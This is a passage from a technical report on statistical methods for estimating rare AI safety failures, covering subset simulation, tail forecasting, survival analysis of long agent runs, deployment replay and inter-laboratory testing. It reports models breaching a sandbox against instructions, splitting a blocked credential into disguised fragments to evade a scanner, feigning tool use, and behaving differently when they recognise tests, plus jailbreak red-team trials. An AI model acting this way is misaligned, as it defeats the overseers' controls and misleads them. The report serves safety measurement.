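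### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Subset simulation* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a measure of how close each trial came to failure. Suppose the filter gives every request a danger score and blocks those that score 50 or more. A failure is then a harmful request that scores below 50.

The team draws 500 harmful requests at random and finds that the lowest-scoring tenth score below 90. It then makes small random changes to those 50 requests until it has 500 that all score below 90. A tenth of these score below 75. The team repeats the process from that tenth, and a tenth of the next batch score below 60. In the last batch, which contains only requests that score below 60, 40 percent score below 50 and get through. The failure rate is the product of these shares:

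0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004

The four batches take about 2,000 evaluations. If the samples in each batch were independent, the standard error would be about 24 percent of the estimate, and direct testing would need roughly 44,000 trials for similar precision. The samples are not fully independent, because altered requests resemble the ones they came from. If this halves the effective size of every batch after the first, the estimate is still about as precise as one from 26,000 direct trials.

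A rule, usually a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, must also accept or reject each change so that a batch keeps the same mix as real requests with scores that low. To apply it, the team needs to know how likely each altered request is in real use. The team can usually calculate this for wind speeds or traffic, but not for text that people write.

An estimate of 0.04 percent with a standard error of 0.01 points would put the filter well below its 0.1 percent limit, after fewer requests than the simplest clean test needs. But the clean test relies only on random sampling, while subset simulation must also reach every kind of failure through small changes. If 0.2 percent of harmful requests are written in cipher, the first batch of 500 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and rewording plain English a little at a time is unlikely to produce one. Arief and colleagues warn of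 the same problem with methods of this kind.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied subset simulation to language models with a system called RARETRAP. They looked for two behaviours that waste computing power: responses of 20,000 tokens or more, and responses that are almost entirely repetition. Both have a natural measure of severity that a program can calculate. RARETRAP needs only prompts and responses, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

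To get a known population of prompts, RARETRAP uses a second language model to turn 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, and the probability of each set of numbers is known exactly. A full run starts with 1,000 prompts. At each further level, it keeps the 100 most severe and generates 900 new ones.

In a result that closely matches the worked example, RARETRAP estimated how often the model Qwen3-14B produces extreme repetition. It passed through three levels with a probability of 0.1 each, and 41 percent of the final batch met the criterion, giving an estimate of 0.00041 from 3,700 evaluations. A direct test with the same number of evaluations would be expected to contain only one or two such responses.

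Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. In four cases they compared RARETRAP with direct sampling, and each time the average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the direct estimate's 95 percent interval. They make no claim about accuracy at rates much lower than those they checked.

They also warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in deployment. Users don't write prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and the choice of helper model changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 54.5 percent of prompts with one helper model and 0.93 percent with another. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, though they may reflect more than the model itself. In the runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial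 prompts, so the results apply to the model and filter together.

The severity measure is another weak point. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold rose from 440 tokens to 645, then to the full 20,000. Such a jump works only if prompts that produce fairly long answers are close to prompts that produce extremely long ones. Many safety failures have no intermediate stage that a step-by-step method could use. As Xun and colleagues point out, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. Tied scores can also bias the estimate, and RARETRAP does not yet correct for them.

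Researchers have tried related methods on much rarer events. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton defined a problem called *low-probability estimation*, which is to estimate how often a small language model, given random text, outputs a particular token if it always outputs the most probable one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies cases in which this happens between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion.

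Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searches for texts that trigger the token. According to Parulekar and Liu, at the lowest rates it often finds none and estimates exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's other method works on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally just before choosing the token. It splits the activations for each text into two parts and recombines parts from different texts, so 1,000 texts give a million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

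Parulekar and Liu instead apply a close relative of subset simulation to the activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better. An overestimate is the less dangerous mistake when checking a safety limit, but a method that usually overestimates does not guarantee an upper bound.

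### Extending a trend past the data

A team may know the failure rate of every request it tested and still be surprised in use, because users will send many more requests and some of them will be worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst one will be. They start by estimating p, the probability of a harmful response, for each query in a test set, and convert it into a score that rises with p:

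ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the share of queries scoring at least that high:

ln(share) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The worst of n queries should have about the score that one query in n reaches. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints the opposite sign for b, but the sign used here follows from the paper's previous line.) Reversing the first formula converts ψ(n) back into a failure rate. The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

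Suppose that in a test, one query in 100 has a failure rate of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries would fail about once in 460 attempts and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60, even though the highest rate observed in the test was 1 in 10,000.

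Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, using AI-written queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 test queries to 90,000. They compared fitting a line to the ten highest scores with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error of each method, converted from a logarithmic scale.

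| Quantity forecast | Error when fitting the ten highest scores | Error when fitting all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries whose failure rate exceeds a set level (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in all queries (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error, which is a factor of 50. For the worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate. The share was 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the worst query's failure rate 34 percent of the time, so a developer who relied on the central forecast would often be less cautious than the true rate warranted.

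Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether its failure rate would exceed one half.

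Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 in the predicted worst-case probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the paper, these errors are 0.14 and 0.18 on questions where the test had not already produced the bad choice, which are the ones a developer would need to forecast.

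All the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same population, and that the trend continues. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a kind that always breaks the model. A test of 1,000 queries would miss that kind 98 percent of the time, and the ten highest scores would then not include it. But a deployment with 100,000 queries would include at least one such query 86 percent of the time. The worst failure rate would then be 100 percent, not the 1 in 60 that the trend predicted. In one set of experiments, the forecasts instead tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extended.

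Angell and colleagues forecast the worst query's failure rate without fitting a line. If F is the share of tested queries with a failure rate at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. Their forecasts were close to the results on held-out queries. However, the formula gives zero probability to a query worse than the worst one tested, so it can't be used to forecast the more extreme failures that Jones and colleagues try to predict.

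### When an attacker keeps trying

For an attacker, the number of attempts at one request may matter more than the number of different requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered within N attempts. Their method, SABER, makes n attempts at each request and fits a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of the different requests. One of the curve's two parameters, α, determines how fast the risk grows:

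share broken within N attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken within n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If an attacker breaks 40 percent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70 percent. In the experiments, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 1.25.)

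Single-attempt success rates can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first try than the more sophisticated ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A team that chose between them using single-attempt results would therefore have tested the model with ADV-LLM, the weaker attack when an attacker can make many attempts.

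SABER's forecasts extend only ten times beyond the data, much less far than those of Jones and colleagues, and the fitted curve applies only to the chosen requests and attack. The formula also implies that every request eventually works. In the example, it predicts that 85 percent of requests will work within 10,000 attempts. If the model would never answer a fifth of the requests, the true share could not exceed 80 percent, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 5,000 attempts.

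### Mistaken flags among rare failures

A search for rare failures gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. With 10,000 samples per query, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 flags about 63 percent of wholly safe queries at least once. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to fail on almost exactly that share of requests. A false positive rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce Olmo-3-7B's 17.9 percent with no real failures.

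Angell and colleagues print examples that show some of the failures are real, but they acknowledge that their AI grader can be wrong. Subtracting its expected mistakes would require knowing its false positive rate to within a few errors per million responses.

Methods that search for the worst cases can make grader errors a bigger problem, because a response wrongly marked as a failure looks like what these methods are searching for. Subset simulation moves towards whatever the grader scores as severe. In the method of Jones and colleagues, a safe query that the grader wrongly flags once in 50 responses may be among the ten queries that determine the forecast.

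The methods produce few enough of these cases for people to check. The last batch in the subset simulation example contains about 200 apparent failures, which a person could judge in a day. If only 50 were real, the last factor would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 and the estimated failure rate from 0.0004 to 0.0001. Failures that the grader misses are harder to correct for, because scoring them as harmless also steers the search away from them.

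## What a short test says about long use

So far, this report has classed each trial as safe or unsafe, regardless of how long it lasted. That suits a filter that handles each request in about a second, but not an agent that works for days when testers have only hours to watch it. Suppose a company plans to sell an agent that works unattended for 100 hours at a time. A team runs 3,000 copies for one hour each, and none does anything unsafe. To estimate the risk at hour 100 from this result, the team would need to know how the risk changes during a run, which it cannot learn from one-hour runs.

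### Hazard and unfinished runs

*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that deals with time to failure. Its basic quantity is the *hazard*, the failure rate per hour among runs that have survived so far. If 1,000 runs are still safe after 50 hours and two of them fail in the next hour, the hazard at that point is about 0.2 percent per hour. Adding up the hazard over the first t hours gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the probability that a run survives those hours is

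S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Most safety tests stop a run before anything goes wrong, and statisticians call such a run *censored*. A textbook chapter, *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*, explains that items may outlast a test because the test is short or because the items last a long time. A censored run shows that failure would have come after the stopping time, but not how long after. Counting it as a run that never fails would make the agent look too safe, while leaving it out would make the agent look too dangerous, because only the failures would remain. Survival analysis instead treats a run that stopped safely at time t as evidence that the agent lasted at least that long, an outcome with probability S(t).

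Treating stopped runs as censored works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the run was to failing. If a monitor halts every run that starts to look suspicious, the halted runs are the ones most likely to have failed next, and treating them as ordinary censored runs makes the estimated hazard too low.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

If the hazard stays constant at λ per hour, H(t) is λt. The likelihood of d failures in T hours, added up over all copies, is then proportional to

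λ^d × e^(−λT)

This formula uses only the number of failures and the total hours. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), a set of papers on testing military equipment, calls T the "total time on test". How the team divides those hours among copies makes no difference. A test with no failures would put the hazard below 0.1 percent per hour whether the team ran 3,000 copies for one hour, 30 copies for 100 hours or one copy for 3,000 hours.

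Test hours are interchangeable only if the hazard is constant. Schenkelberg (2017), writing for reliability engineers, complains that people often forget this. If the hazard changes over time, adding another unit to a 1,000-hour test does not show how any unit will behave in its second thousand hours.

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean one-hour runs put the one-hour failure rate below 0.1 percent. To extend that to longer runs, the team has to assume how the cumulative hazard grows. A common choice is the Weibull model:

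H(t) = H(1) × t^k

The shape parameter k is 1 if the hazard stays constant during a run, below 1 if it falls, and above 1 if it rises. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with the clean result, at 95 percent confidence, for runs of three lengths.

| Hazard during a run | k | 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Constant | 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
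| Rises | 1.5 | 3.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Rises in proportion to time | 2 | 9.5% | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% |

If the hazard is constant, 3,000 clean runs imply that a 100-hour run fails at most about 10 percent of the time. If the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time, as in the last row, those runs are consistent with near-certain failure. The agent may still be safe, but the test gives almost no evidence of it. If the hazard were zero for two hours and then jumped, the test would set no upper limit on the probability of failure.

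Assuming a constant hazard rate is cautious if the real rate is falling, as NASA (2023) notes in slides on testing electronics, but it underestimates the risk of long use if the real rate is rising.

The team could have spent its 3,000 hours on 30 runs of 100 hours each. If all 30 were clean, the 100-hour failure rate would be below 9.5 percent, the same figure as in the constant-hazard row, without any assumption about the hazard. But the team would know much less about the first hour, because its upper bound on the one-hour failure rate would rise from 0.1 percent to 9.5 percent. This is usually a good tradeoff for a product that works 100 hours at a time.

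Showing directly that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 100-hour runs fail would take 2,995 runs without a failure, or 299,500 hours in total. A team with enough computers could do this in ten working days by running two batches of 1,500 copies, one after the other. Each batch takes 100 hours, and ten working days span about 270 hours from the first morning to the last evening.

### Whether the hazard of AI agents rises or falls

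Most of the evidence about how an agent's hazard changes over a task comes from whether agents complete their tasks, rather than whether they behave safely. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on tasks of different lengths fit well with a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

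Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which every model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6. If safety failures behaved the same way, the first row of the table would apply, and short tests would be more informative than they seem.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's success curves cannot support this conclusion, because they compare different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks and never fails on the rest. It completes 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 percent of two-hour tasks and about 56 percent of three-hour tasks. Its hourly failure rate seems to fall from 25 percent in the first hour to 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, although the rate within each task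 never changes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Running the same task more than once can separate the two explanations. Two runs of a task carry twice the cumulative hazard of one run. If the hazard is constant, one run of a task twice as long does too, so the agent should succeed in both of two runs at one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds in one run at two-hour tasks. In the example, both rates are 62.5 percent. If the agent does better on the pairs of short runs than on the single long runs, its hazard rises within a task, and if it does worse, its hazard falls.

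Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in an older release of the data, the results suggested a rising hazard. In a newer release, nine of the ten most capable models showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when Zhao looked separately at tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. The older result could also arise because tasks become harder for AI agents faster than they become longer for people. It also depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as the independence of repeated runs of a task.

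A more direct approach is to lengthen the tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs and fitted three types of curve to each of 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, the best fit was geometric decay, which corresponds to a constant probability of failure at each step. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply, and strong models were almost perfect until that point. This sharp drop is the worst case for a short test, because runs that stop just before it show no sign of it.

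None of these studies shows which row of the table applies to a safety test. An agent may fail at a task harmlessly, or complete it by breaking a rule. Ord and Zhao also measure time by how long a person would need to do the task, while a safety limit may refer to hours of actual use. Until someone measures when unsafe actions happen, the team has to assume a value for k and state that assumption.

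### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

Long runs have already exposed unsafe behaviour that shorter tests did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model the company had built to work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

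In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, the enclosed environment in which it ran, was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and used it to submit its results. Earlier models had given up in this situation. A test that stopped every run after 30 minutes would have missed the breach.

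In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into disguised fragments and reassembled it later. OpenAI notes that each step of such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. A longer trial is therefore not enough if the grader still judges one action at a time.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. A rule that a model follows in its first hour may have no effect by its twentieth, which is a reason to expect the hazard to rise. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer.

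The account doesn't give the number of runs, hours or failures, so nobody can estimate a hazard from it. Longer runs contain more failures even when the hazard is constant. The model was also more persistent than its predecessors, so some of the new behaviour may be due to the model rather than the length of its runs.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but the result is itself censored, because a failure could still occur after those weeks.

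### Attackers who ran out of time

Human attacks on a safeguard also produce censored data, because the attackers stop when the trial ends or they lose interest, and nobody learns how much longer they would have needed. Anthropic ran two such trials of classifiers, filters that guard an AI model. In both, testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, and Anthropic's web post of the same title (2025) adds the results of a public demo.

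| | First trial | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Testers | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Best result by one tester | 6 questions in full detail | All 8 questions (four testers) |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

If the hazard is constant, the first trial shows with 95 percent confidence that testers would find at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Using the low estimate of the hours, the limit is one per 1,100. The demo's single jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 780 hours. The two results are compatible even though only the demo produced a jailbreak, because a safeguard that breaks once per 3,700 hours on average would have a 28 percent chance of getting through the first trial unbroken.

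This doesn't show that the safeguards were equally strong, and the hours from the two trials should not be pooled. Anthropic does not say that both trials tested the same version. The first used a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and by the time of the demo the company had built an improved version with far fewer refusals. The questions also differed, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics in the first trial but only chemical weapons in the second.

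The scoring rule mattered here as well. One report in the first trial seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that released some text the classifier had already flagged. They did not count it against the classifier, though someone who relies on the whole system would count it as a failure.

The timing of the demo's results casts doubt on the assumption of a constant hazard. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, and four testers did so in the last two. If the hazard had been constant and the testers had worked the same number of hours each day, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7 percent. That figure overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results and Anthropic does not give the hours for each day, so the assumption of equal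 hours can't be checked. But a rising hazard is plausible, because testers learn from failed attempts and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it would have reported that nobody got through all eight questions.

The hours also came from many people who each worked for a short time, an average of about 26 hours per tester in the first trial and about 11 in the demo. We can't infer much from these figures about an attacker who works on the problem for a year.

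Even if the hazard is constant, a short test gives limited reassurance about a safeguard in wide use. If 1,000 attackers each spent ten hours a week on it, the limit from the first trial would allow up to about six universal jailbreaks a week, and other attackers could use any one of them if its finder shared it. On the other hand, the demo's testers had an automatic grader to tell them how they were doing, which real attackers would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, but in real use it could update them after an attack.

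### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer that already has a model in use can get evidence about ordinary use before releasing the next one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that OpenAI uses to replay past conversations:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps the conversation up to each message and deletes the rest.
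2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. AI graders with fixed instructions count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

Because the requests come from real users, the method avoids much of the problem of unrepresentative test prompts. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about using tools. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT use.

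The strongest part of the study is its forecast for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered a first version on March 6, before the model's release. They then improved the replay software and froze a new forecast on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecast was blind, though not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

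### How well the forecasts did

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with the prompts OpenAI selected from its models' past failures. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the right direction 92 percent of the time, while the selected prompts did so 54 percent of the time.

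Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13, pooled over three releases. The two methods differed in only five cases, and replay was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the selected prompts, so those prompts gave no sign that the rate in real use had risen or fallen. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast, and replay got all four right. When the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, replay did no better than the selected prompts. It got 8 of 14 cases right, and the selected prompts got 9.

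Forecasting the actual rates was harder. An obvious alternative to replay is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay's forecasts were more accurate than this in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that replay is better overall (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less.

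The overall comparison depends heavily on one common failure, in which the model states a claim as fact despite signs in its reasoning that the claim is false. Replay predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, the old model's rate was 268, and the real rate was 322. Without this category, replay would have had the better average score. That is a reason to repeat the study with more releases, but not to discard the result, because a developer does not know in advance which category will go wrong.

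The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The old model's rate had been 11, so replay predicted a steep fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

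Outside testers rarely have access to a company's private conversations. As a substitute, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. Outside testers could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, but not a precise rate.

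### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the misses, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations then match real use, so any remaining difference must come from the replay set-up. Comparing these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of the old model's conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations.

The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software, since fixed, that generated replies differently from the live product. Tools are a harder problem, because their results depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation.

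Changes in what users ask for also matter. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between successive models. OpenAI also adjusts its models' instructions after release, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Recent conversations may still be a better basis for a forecast than a sample spread over several months.

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing the two cannot reveal the graders' mistakes. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would add about 10 cases per 100,000 replies to both. The recorded rate of extremist content in real use was 4.6 per 100,000, so even a very good grader could have flagged many of those cases by mistake. A close match between forecast and outcome shows that the forecast predicts what the graders will report, which is useful only if the graders are accurate.

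### The rarest failure the audit could find

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 sampled replies found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind could be and still go undetected. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds with a total risk of error of 5 percent, so each kind had to reach ten occurrences with a probability of 99.5 percent. This requires about 20 expected occurrences, which is a rate of about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286 percent).

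If the audit could recognise a new kind of misbehaviour from a single example, the rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower. But the assumption that ten examples are always enough is largely untested. The evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1.

With a failure limit of 1 in 35,000, a product that sends a million replies a day could still fail nearly 30 times a day. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. They suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in methods for estimating rare events, but they have not yet tried this.

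### When a model recognises a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently, which biases the result. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate in use)

Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time in use, but recognises 99 percent of test trials as tests and never fails in those. On average, it would fail 0.01 percent of test trials. It would pass the test of 2,995 clean trials 74 percent of the time, although its failure rate in use is ten times the limit. Testing could also overstate the failure rate if a model took more risks in trials it recognised as having no real consequences.

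Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. They showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The main clues seemed to be obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

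A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. The model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2 and 26.8 percent of samples in two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming, compared with 0.018 percent in real conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure, far closer than the conventional tests.

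That comparison used GPT-5.2's replays of its own conversations, so it does not show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when it replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. But this kind of search finds only what a model writes down, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. The study also did not measure how much recognition changes the failure rate, so a tester cannot use its figures to correct a conventional test.

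### Failures that build up slowly

Replaying more conversations does not help with failures that develop gradually, because each replay contains only one reply from the new model, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose the new model is slightly too ready to agree with a troubled user, and each agreement makes the next a little more likely. After 50 replies it may be reinforcing a delusion. Replay would show only the first small step, because the earlier replies come from the steadier old model. Replay therefore estimates the new model's hazard (its risk of failing) after the old model's replies, rather than after its own replies, which is the hazard users face.

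Replay can still reveal some problems with long conversations, such as the new model forgetting an instruction from the beginning, if the sample includes a long conversation. Early experiments also found that generating several replies in a row did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those experiments covered the failures in the study's categories, and the graders judged only the last reply of each conversation.

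The gap is wider for agents, which leave files, notes and half-finished changes behind them. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulator had aids including the original session, the project's files and records of past tool use, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell simulated work from real work. It mistook simulated work for real 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent without the aids.

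This lets developers replay much longer tasks, but each replay still starts from the old agent's history. A simulated environment may also lack the weaknesses of the real one. OpenAI's long-running model escaped by finding a flaw in its sandbox, and developers can hardly rely on a simulator to reproduce a flaw that nobody knows about. To observe slow failures before release, a developer has to let the new agent build up its own history in a realistic environment, for as long as it will run in use.

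## Testing shared between organisations

In a *shared testing programme*, several organisations test the same system, or use the same protocol, and pool or compare their results. In ten working days, five teams can write five times as many original requests and run five times as many long trials as one team. One well-funded team could often run the extra trials itself, but it could not find out alone how much its result depends on its own way of testing.

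### Variation within and between laboratories

Chemists have the same problem when several laboratories measure one material and get different answers. ISO 5725, the international standard for studying such differences, separates two properties of a measurement. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the measurement under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method with their own staff and equipment. In terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation:

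reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

In a test with many trials, the repeatability variance is mainly sampling noise, which shrinks as trials accumulate. The between-laboratory variance comes from differences in scaffolds, time limits, computers and graders, so running more trials at the same laboratory does not reduce it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance at each step.

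If k laboratories each run n trials and the true pass rate is p, their average has

standard error = √[ (between-laboratory variance + p(1 − p)/n) / k ]

Suppose the pass rate is near 50 percent and the laboratories' set-ups shift their results by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Laboratories | Trials in each | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3.1 points |
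| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 1.0 points |

Five laboratories running 200 trials each give a more accurate estimate than one running 5,000. A single laboratory's true standard error can never fall below 3 points, however many trials it runs. It could not detect this from its own data, which show only the sampling noise, so it would report a standard error of 0.7 points.

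The laboratories can estimate the spread between them from their results. Suppose each runs 1,000 trials and they get pass rates of 46, 48, 50, 51 and 55 percent. The variance of these five numbers is 11.5. Sampling noise accounts for 2,500/1,000, or 2.5, which leaves 9 for the differences between laboratories, a standard deviation of 3 points. But five laboratories are too few to estimate this precisely, and the same results are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from about 1.3 to 9.6 points. The 95 percent interval for the average is therefore about 4.2 points either side, wider than the 3 points the usual large-sample formula would give.

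Adding a laboratory costs more than adding trials, since somebody has to arrange access and set up the test again. The cheapest design for a given precision gives each laboratory

n = √[ (cost of a laboratory / cost of a trial) × p(1 − p) / between-laboratory variance ]

If setting up a laboratory costs as much as 1,000 trials, that comes to about 530 trials each.

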